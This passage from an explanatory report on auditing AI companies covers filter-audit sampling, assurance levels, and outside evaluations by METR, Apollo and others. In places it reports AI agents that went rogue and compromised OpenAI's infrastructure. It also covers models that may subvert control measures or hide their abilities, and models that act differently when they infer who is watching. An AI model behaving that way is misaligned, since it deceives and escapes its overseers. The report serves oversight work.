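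Gomez and colleagues choose audit topics by working backwards from a harm. For a catastrophic cyberattack, they trace how an attacker could use the model and list the safeguards that should stop the attack, such as the filter, monitoring and incident response. Each safeguard is a candidate for an audit. Their sample plan allows 100 days to audit a filter and 80 to audit incident response, so a small team could complete only a few audits a year.

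The company then has to decide who does the work. Employees know the systems and keep sensitive data inside the company, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but the company has to share more secrets with it, and the firm may also want to sell it consulting. The paper favours having an employee run the function and hire specialists for particular audits. The company can change the arrangement later. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and did most of it in-house by 2024.

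Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two to three years. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major AI model releases, so a filter that passed its audit in January could be protecting its third new model by December. Auditors could come back more often, but each visit takes time from the engineers who run the safeguards, so Gomez and colleagues reserve quarterly audits for the riskiest areas and for the period after a serious incident. For a sudden problem, auditors can do a narrower review in six to eight weeks. Programs can also test some controls continuously, but someone then has to audit the programs.

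The hardest decision is what auditors may see. If they see only policies and system descriptions, they can judge a control's design but not whether staff follow it. To check that, they need interviews and incident records. To test a model or a filter, they need technical material such as logs and test results. But each person given access to this material could leak it or have it stolen. Companies can limit access instead of refusing it. OpenAI, for example, let Apollo Research read the internal reasoning of two models, but only for a limited time and at a limited rate. An auditor of a filter needs its logs and a way to run tests on it, but usually not the model's weights.

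### One filter, from scope to re-test

In this invented example, a board approves an audit of the filter that blocks help with biological weapons. The chief audit executive first writes down what she will test: whether the filter ran from January to June everywhere that people other than staff could type a request, and whether it catches 95% of harmful requests, as the safety team claims. She defines "harmful" and "failure" before testing so that nobody can adjust the definitions to fit the results. One of her auditors helped build the filter last year, so she gives him other work, because the Institute of Internal Auditors does not want people auditing activities they were recently responsible for.

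Next she asks the product team for a list of every surface, meaning every product or platform through which people can reach the model. They list 14. She checks the list against payment and compute records and finds a fifteenth, a platform where contractors rate the model's answers. It carries 2% of the traffic. The product team left it out because they think of it as an internal tool.

She draws 60 random requests from each of the 15 surfaces and looks for them in the filter's log. On 13 surfaces she finds all 60. On a partner's app, which carries 10% of the traffic, three of the 60 are missing because the filter was overloaded and the system let them through unchecked. On the contractors' platform, all 60 are missing. Weighted by traffic, the filter skipped about 2.5% of requests, with 2% from the contractors' platform and 0.5% from the app. Pooling all 900 tests without weighting would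 have given 7%.

To check the filter's recall, her team repeats the safety team's test, in which the filter reportedly blocked 570 of 600 harmful requests, or 95%. In the repeat it blocks 564, or 94%, so the report was accurate. But the engineers have worked with those 600 requests for a year and may have tuned the filter to them, so she hires a biosecurity specialist to write 200 new ones. The filter blocks only 164 of these, or 82%. At 95% confidence, its recall on requests of this kind is at least 77%. The specialist's requests may be harder than those of real attackers, so 82% isn't necessarily a better estimate of recall in real use than 94%, but the safety team can no longer promise 95% for unfamiliar requests.

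She grades the three exceptions by possible harm rather than by the number of missing requests. She rates the gap on the contractors' platform "high", because anyone there could have asked for help with a weapon without the filter checking the request. Managers argue for "medium", saying that vendors vet the contractors. She asks for proof, and two of the five vendors have none. She keeps her rating and includes the managers' objection in the report. She also rates the low recall on new requests "high". She rates the overloads on the partner's app "medium", because they affected few requests, apparently at random.

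For each finding, the board receives the rating, the likely consequences, a recommended fix, the managers' response, the name of the person responsible and a deadline. Gomez and colleagues use much the same format for their sample finding, in which a company deleted conversation data before investigators could use it. When the chief audit executive meets the board alone, a director asks whether anybody misused the contractors' platform. She says she tested only whether the filter ran, and the board orders a search of the stored conversations.

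In September, managers report that they have repaired everything. She draws 300 new requests from the contractors' platform and finds them all in the log, so she can say with 95% confidence that the filter now skips at most 1% of requests there. She closes that finding but keeps the one on the partner's app open, because two of 60 requests there still get past the filter.

The engineers have also retrained the filter, and it now blocks 196 of the specialist's 200 requests. But they used those requests in the retraining, so the auditor orders 200 new ones. The filter blocks 176 of these, or 88%. With tests this small, even the rise from 82% could be due to chance. The board has to decide whether to accept 88%, pay for more work or restrict the product. The auditor shouldn't make this decision, because she may later have to audit the result.

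### Where insiders have the advantage

Outside auditors could carry out the same steps, but they would find some of them harder and others easier.

| Step | Advantage of insiders | Advantage of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Hear what worries the staff | Don't share the company's assumptions about what is "internal" |
| List of surfaces | Can search payment and compute records | Might remember a type of surface from another company |
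| Sample | Can use raw logs without moving private data | Managers can't influence their choice through office friendships |
| Re-performance | Can test exactly what the company has deployed | Can write requests that the engineers have never seen |
| Grading | Can tell a good technical excuse from a bad one | Have no colleagues to disappoint |
| Report | Can tell the board everything, including secrets | The public is more likely to believe them |
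| Re-test | Are still there when the repair is finished | Have no part in the repair |

The list of surfaces probably matters most, because a mistake there affects every later step. An internal auditor can look for platforms missing from the company's list, whereas METR's reviewers of Anthropic's misalignment section had only the company's document. Outsiders are most useful for writing and grading the test requests, where familiarity with the filter is a disadvantage. This supports the paper's case for combining internal and outside audits.

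### How many companies have one

Few AI companies promise anything of the kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, one of which was internal audit. Seven companies scored 0% on it: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework falls under the company's general governance procedures, which include independent internal audit. It is unclear, though, whether the auditors would judge the AI risks themselves or only check that staff followed the procedure. Anthropic scored 25%, and Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10% each. The study gives two figures for G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates: 10% and 25%.

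A score of 0% means that the framework doesn't mention internal audit, but the company may still have internal auditors. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA are listed companies and almost certainly have internal auditors for their finances. Their frameworks don't give those auditors a role in catastrophic AI risk. A private company such as OpenAI might also do more than it publishes. Companies also sometimes do less than they publish. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually publish them.

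The law may give companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. In California, a large AI developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A company that skips an annual internal audit might therefore be fined only if it had promised one. Stelling and colleagues see this exposure as part of a framework's purpose, since it holds the company to its commitments.

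The scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic's 25% is for the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, after the assessment closed. Readers should check a company's current framework before quoting its score.

### What Commitment 8 asks of boards

The European Union has begun to push companies in this direction. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can sign its Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Gomez and colleagues, Commitment 8 of the code requires signatories to define and document who is responsible for assessing how they identify, reduce and monitor systemic risks, such as large-scale misuse. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body, which oversees those risks.

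To meet this commitment, a board has to know who is checking the company's risk management and has to receive the results. But the code lets the company decide how to organise the checking and whether to use employees or an outside firm, so a company could sign it without setting up the kind of team that Schuett describes.

Schuett had argued that voluntary adoption wouldn't be enough and that regulation might eventually have to require internal audit. He noted that the AI Act has no rules on it but thought the code, then unfinished, might include some. Commitment 8 partly does, though how much a board learns from it will depend largely on whom the company chooses and what that person may see. The Institute of Internal Auditors sensibly suggests that directors ask whether any limits on scope, access or resources have kept the auditors from doing their job.

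### Objections to relying on insiders

Internal audit slows companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods and delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that a rushed release can be expensive too. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors may not react as strongly to a hidden weakness in a safeguard, so a company can't count on its share price benefiting from the delay.

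Critics can also object that auditors don't understand machine learning. Schuett agrees that few people know both fields, and suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. Under the professional standards, auditors may take on only work for which they have or can acquire the skills, and they can hire outside experts. Much of the work doesn't require knowledge of machine learning. For example, an ordinary IT auditor could have found Anthropic's eleven-month gap by tracing a single request. The objection is stronger for audits of whether a model hides its abilities during tests, because even specialists have no settled method for determining that.

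Recruiting auditors from the safety team would solve part of the skills problem but could leave them checking their own work. Gomez and colleagues therefore want these recruits to have a cooling-off period before auditing anything they helped design.

Auditors' dependence on the company for their careers is a more serious worry. Schuett cites research showing that internal auditors constantly struggle to stay independent of executives, who find informal ways to influence them. The board's control over dismissals helps, but an auditor may still hope for a better job in the product team or own shares that would rise in value after a launch. A company could avoid paying its internal auditors in shares, and outside auditors could repeat some of the internal auditors' tests.

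Independence from the executives also helps little if the board is weak. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because members felt he had withheld important information. Some of those members had to resign after protests from staff and the public. Schuett finds it hard to say whether internal audit would have changed anything. It might have given the directors better evidence, but it could not have made the staff accept their decision.

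An audit can give false assurance. Boeing had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, but audits of actual practice found that staff systematically failed to follow them. An auditor who read only the procedures could have given the company a good report. Gomez and colleagues want auditors to state openly when limited access weakens their conclusions, but this helps only if the board reads more than the overall rating.

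Research in other industries associates internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, according to Schuett. This may only be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. He knew of no leading AI developer with an internal audit function when he wrote, so he could not measure its effect on AI safeguards.

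## Outside audits: access, independence and level of assurance

If an internal auditor finds that a filter skipped 2.5% of requests, she can tell the board, but customers and regulators may never hear about it. An outside auditor can inform customers and regulators if the company gives her enough access to measure the failure rate and lets her publish enough to be useful. Her conclusion therefore depends as much on the terms of her access as on her sample.

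### What an outsider needs before she can project

In a hypothetical audit with invented figures, an outside auditor wants to know how often a company's filter failed to run between January and March. She gets a complete list of the 20 million requests the company's machines answered, draws 300 at random and looks each one up in the filter's raw log. She finds all 300, so she can say with 95% confidence that the filter skipped at most 1% of requests.

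Without the complete list, the auditor has to draw her sample from whatever list the company gives her, and the 1% figure applies only to the requests on that list. If the company's only objection is to showing her 20 million customer records, it can number them and give her a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that would change if anybody altered an entry. She then picks 300 numbers at random and sees only those records. She still has to check the total number of records against an independent source, such as the compute records.

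If the company picks the 300 requests an auditor checks, the auditor can report only that those 300 passed. Even if the filter skipped one in five of 20 million requests, the company could pick all 300 from the 16 million that the filter did screen.

Companies may also prefer to give the auditor a summary instead of the raw log. Suppose the summary shows only a share r of the skipped requests, because the program that produced it counts some errors as successes. A clean sample then means that r times the true rate is at most 1%, so the upper limit on the true rate is 1%/r. That limit is 2% if r is one half and 10% if r is one tenth. The auditor can't measure r without the raw log.

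Interviews with staff help the auditor find out whether she is testing the right thing, though they don't change this arithmetic. Suppose ten of the company's 500 engineers know about a platform that bypasses the filter. If she interviews 30 engineers at random, she has a 46% chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If the company chooses the 30, her chance may be zero. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

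An auditor's freedom to publish matters mostly to her readers. Suppose a faulty control has a 28% chance of passing an audit, as in an earlier example. If the company can hire four auditors in turn and publish only a clean result, its chance of getting one rises to 73%. Readers would see an honest report from a competent auditor and wouldn't know about any other audits.

An outside auditor also needs enough time and access to the version of the system that customers will receive. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not verify the final configuration, so readers had to rely on OpenAI's word about the version that customers received. According to NPR, SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for evaluating Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four.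 AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

An auditor can also decline to give an opinion. Apollo Research's list of its assessments, *Scheming research*, records that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Readers shouldn't count a missing opinion as a pass. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may do.

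### Four levels of assurance

An "audit" can mean three weeks of sending prompts to a model or a year inside the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so readers could tell such audits apart.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can claim | What she could still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; prompts to several versions of one system, some internal documents | She found no glaring problem in that system | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Now |
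| AAL-2, moderate | At least months; samples of logs, computing records, past decisions, interviews across departments | She checked the company's claims against direct evidence and repeated some of its tests | Problems in areas she didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models and their weights, training data, any process or decision | She saw every major training run and deployment | Sabotaged monitoring tools, collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
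| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company complied, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Possibly late 2027 |

The last column gives estimates from January 2026. The dates for the two highest levels assumed that significant investment would soon begin, and the paper called AAL-4 infeasible at the time. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. As a loose estimate, an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

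For projecting from a sample, the biggest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the areas she sampled are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving her. An AAL-3 auditor can test part of that assumption through *compute accounting*, which tracks what the company's processors were used for and can reveal a large undisclosed training run. Her 300 clean requests would support the same 1% limit at either level, but at AAL-3 she has much better reason to believe that her list was complete.

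The levels set no minimum sample size, so one auditor could read 20 records and another 2,000, and both could report AAL-2. Auditors should therefore publish their sample sizes and confidence bounds next to the level.

Even a careful audit of one part of a company can mislead people about the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an *abstraction error*. For example, an auditor may approve the flagship product while an internal version with fewer protections creates more of the risk, or the company may relax a filter's threshold soon after the audit. They therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and automatically withdraw any conclusion when an important assumption behind it no longer holds.

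Some technical arrangements protect both the company's secrets and the auditor's test questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot involving Google DeepMind in which, according to the company's researchers, Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried a similar arrangement, but only on small systems that weren't in public use.

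### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without people's knowledge or permission. METR did the assessment between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four.

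The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits after they commented. This was an improvement on some other arrangements. In June, for example, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post.

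But any company could have left the pilot silently before approving the disclosure of its information, so readers can't tell whether the four companies in the report are all that started. If companies are more likely to leave when their results look bad, those that stay will look better on average than all those that started.

The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. The published report mentions every redaction where METR judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and no others. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected some decisions. It challenged relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

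METR stands by its conclusions, and few auditors are this open about how they reached theirs. Still, these choices all tend to make the companies look better, so the report is best read as a somewhat favourable account. The pilot seems to fall between the first two levels of the AAL scale. METR looked at whole companies and unreleased models, which goes beyond AAL-1, but it relied heavily on what the companies told it.

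### Inside OpenAI in July and August

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI twice in the summer of 2026. One group investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. Two METR employees and one Redwood employee spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's opening statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had only two days at first and that OpenAI later invited them back twice.

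The outside auditors focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded earlier incidents from training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set these terms and that the whole episode lasted two months. Even if the resulting 91-page report is very thorough about that week, it may be weak evidence about the other seven or so.

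METR took no payment for this work. It also stated that OpenAI had made no redactions that mattered to the conclusions, apart from any noted in the report. Without such a statement, a reader can't tell whether a redaction is trivial or hides the main finding.

From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. The test produced the coverage estimate of 75% to 94% discussed earlier. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, that someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and that they worked on company devices that never left the building.

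OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and this time the researchers could not independently disclose what it had redacted. They also had not verified the repairs OpenAI said it had made.

The two audits involved the same company and nearly the same evaluators, in overlapping weeks. Only the evaluators who investigated the incident could tell readers whether redactions mattered, although those who tested the monitoring seem to have had deeper access to the code. A reader can't infer the terms of an audit from the auditor's name, so each report has to state them.

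### Apollo's complaint about its scope

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced assessments with four organisations. METR and Apollo Research would study whether models work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, a non-profit lab, would examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, would help analyse training runs.

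Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the terms for a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the agreed claims, which concern *subversion*, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the measures that keep it or its successors under control. Apollo would assess whether training had rewarded subversion, whether strong tests could provoke it, whether it had happened during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

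The claim about internal use is that models have not attempted subversion at all. Sampling can hardly establish this, because it can easily miss a single attempt. But if Apollo could sample from all internal runs, it could put an upper limit on how common attempts were.

OpenAI kept considerable control over the evidence. It could withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it was unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The same condition applied to redactions, and Apollo could explain how they affected its conclusions.

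The rules on interviews were stricter. OpenAI chose which employees Apollo could talk to, though Apollo could suggest others. If anyone else approached the evaluators, the evaluators had to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an engineer would have had little chance to report a problem discreetly. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who also objects that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

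Apollo could publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm something, Apollo could say so. These terms protect OpenAI against rumours, but they also let it decide whether some evidence reaches the public.

The other assessors had different limits. METR could set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed. In October, METR had written that independent researchers should ideally have access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Transluce had six weeks and could not publish results about models that OpenAI used only internally.

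By 5 December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a social media post in which Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted Apollo's full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued.

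Part of the disagreement may be about timing, since Meinke refers to the full scope and Chen to the initial access. But even for the first stage, OpenAI's announcement promised Apollo "selected public and unreleased models", along with training data, test results and monitoring records. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI was offering less than it had announced. Nightingale reached the same conclusion and considered the access insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess.

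If that limit stayed in place, Apollo could draw a conclusion about that part of that model's training, but it could say little about other models and hardly anything about whether subversion had occurred during internal use. Apollo should then leave those claims out of its report rather than assess them on weak evidence. The talks were ongoing when Faisal wrote, so OpenAI may still widen the scope.

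### Who chooses and pays the auditor

All these engagements depended on the company's consent, and an auditor who annoys a company may not be invited back. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports the best-known economic experiment measuring how much damage this kind of dependence can do.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Economists working with the regulator randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system for two years, while the rest kept the old one.

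Under the new system, factories could no longer choose their auditors, who were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

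A confidence bound would not have revealed this. If an auditor had reported 17 violations in 240 readings (7%), the 95% upper bound would have been below 11%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest people with honest ones.

The experiment is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives can distort results. But it tested several changes together, so we can't tell from its main result how much of the improvement came from payment, random assignment or repeated measurements.

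AI companies could copy some of these changes more easily than others. Repeating measurements should work well. A second auditor could re-test a random part of the first auditor's sample, and stored logs are easier to check again than past chimney emissions. Random assignment would be harder, because there are only a few leading AI companies and not many auditors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says that few outside organisations can assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely.

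Paying auditors from a central fund would help less than it did in Gujarat, because AI evaluators can depend on companies for things other than payment. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its assessments, yet it discloses that access to non-public models and free use of AI products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Even with a central fund, auditors would still need a legal right of access or a contract that the company can't end just because it dislikes their findings.

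Gujarat also had an agreed limit on pollution and instruments to measure it. No such instrument exists for subversion, so an AI company's auditor could be wrong even with perfect incentives. The regulator in Gujarat could also penalise factories on the basis of honest reports, whereas a company that gets a bad voluntary audit may face only embarrassment.

Some current arrangements would worry a financial auditor. In September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Another part of Anthropic already works with Accenture to promote its AI tools to businesses, and NPR notes that neither company addressed the potential conflict in its press release. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before the two agreed on their assessment. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's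 own researchers, so the engagement looks more like consulting than auditing.

People also move between outside auditing and AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a policy report on auditing and regulating frontier AI, lists a contributor who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who has since joined OpenAI. This doesn't imply that anybody's judgement was biased, since experts with the right skills have few places to work. But outside auditors, like internal ones, may hope for a better job at the company, so Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions. From AAL-3 upwards, they also want somebody other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

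### What the rules require

Illinois has set the clearest legal requirement for outside audits. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will require frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, starting on 1 January 2028. MINT Research mentions no required sampling method or assurance level in its account of the law.

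A compliance audit checks whether a company met its obligations, which may not include showing that its filters catch much harmful use. How much readers can learn about the filters from an audit will therefore depend largely on how specific the obligations are and whether the published summaries describe how the auditor chose what to test.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to hire an auditor, so a company could comply by reporting that it had used none. It also doesn't specify a sampling method or a level of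 assurance.

Ziosi describes this approach as "trust but verify". Companies design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, and government bodies get powers to check the companies' claims. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its system of outside assessment.

Two other California proposals deal with the auditors themselves. In its spring 2025 version, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would have been voluntary and would have brought some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, also from 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report auditors' misconduct. In those versions, neither bill would have required developers to have their safeguards audited or set how many items an auditor must test.

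On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and NPR's coverage mentions no sampling method or level of assurance in it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November assessments support its commitments under the accord. By that standard, both a six-week assessment with pre-approved staff and a four-month assessment can count towards the promise.

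NPR reported shortly after the signing that no law yet made outside evaluations mandatory. The Illinois law doesn't contradict this, because its requirement starts in 2028 and concerns compliance. The European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but doesn't require them. So for now, a company can choose its auditor, decide what the auditor may see and end the arrangement.

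### Whether auditors can keep pace

Some people who support outside audits doubt that auditors can keep up even with good access. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release and that he expects the problem to get worse. At the usual pace of releases, a longer audit of four months that starts on release day will end after the next model is out.

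The systems are also becoming harder to test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says results vary more when evaluators test a whole system or several agents working together than when they test a single model. In August, Transluce reported that models behave somewhat differently depending on who they infer the user is. Their answers tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have identified the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

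Evaluators can use AI to work faster, with mixed results. The investigators at OpenAI had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said that the reasoning of the agents under investigation often swayed the analysis.

Much of an audit doesn't depend on the newest model, which is a reason for optimism. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking things more often the faster they change, from yearly reviews of governance to continuous automated checks of filter settings. Auditors can determine whether a filter ran on a particular request as easily for a new model as for an old one.

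Evaluators have also learned about the models themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research thinks there is now pretty strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks for the sake of very long-term goals. Conrad Stosz of Transluce considers evaluations among the industry's best evidence about safety. Funding is less scarce than it was, at least for METR, the best-known group, which said in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

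The sceptics are probably right about audits of what a model might do, and the optimists about audits of whether a company applied its safeguards. Chiodo suggests checking models when nothing suggests they are being observed, which in practice means sampling from ordinary use. Steinhardt objects that such samples don't let auditors anticipate new problems. Both points hold, because a random sample can be used to estimate how often a problem has occurred but can't reveal one that hasn't happened yet.

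Embedding auditors inside companies would help them keep up with new models, since they could see each one before its release and wouldn't have to negotiate access every time. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo worries that auditors who drink with the staff on Fridays will find it hard to criticise them. Companies could reduce this risk by replacing embedded auditors every few months, but each new auditor would need time to learn the systems, which would make audits slower again.
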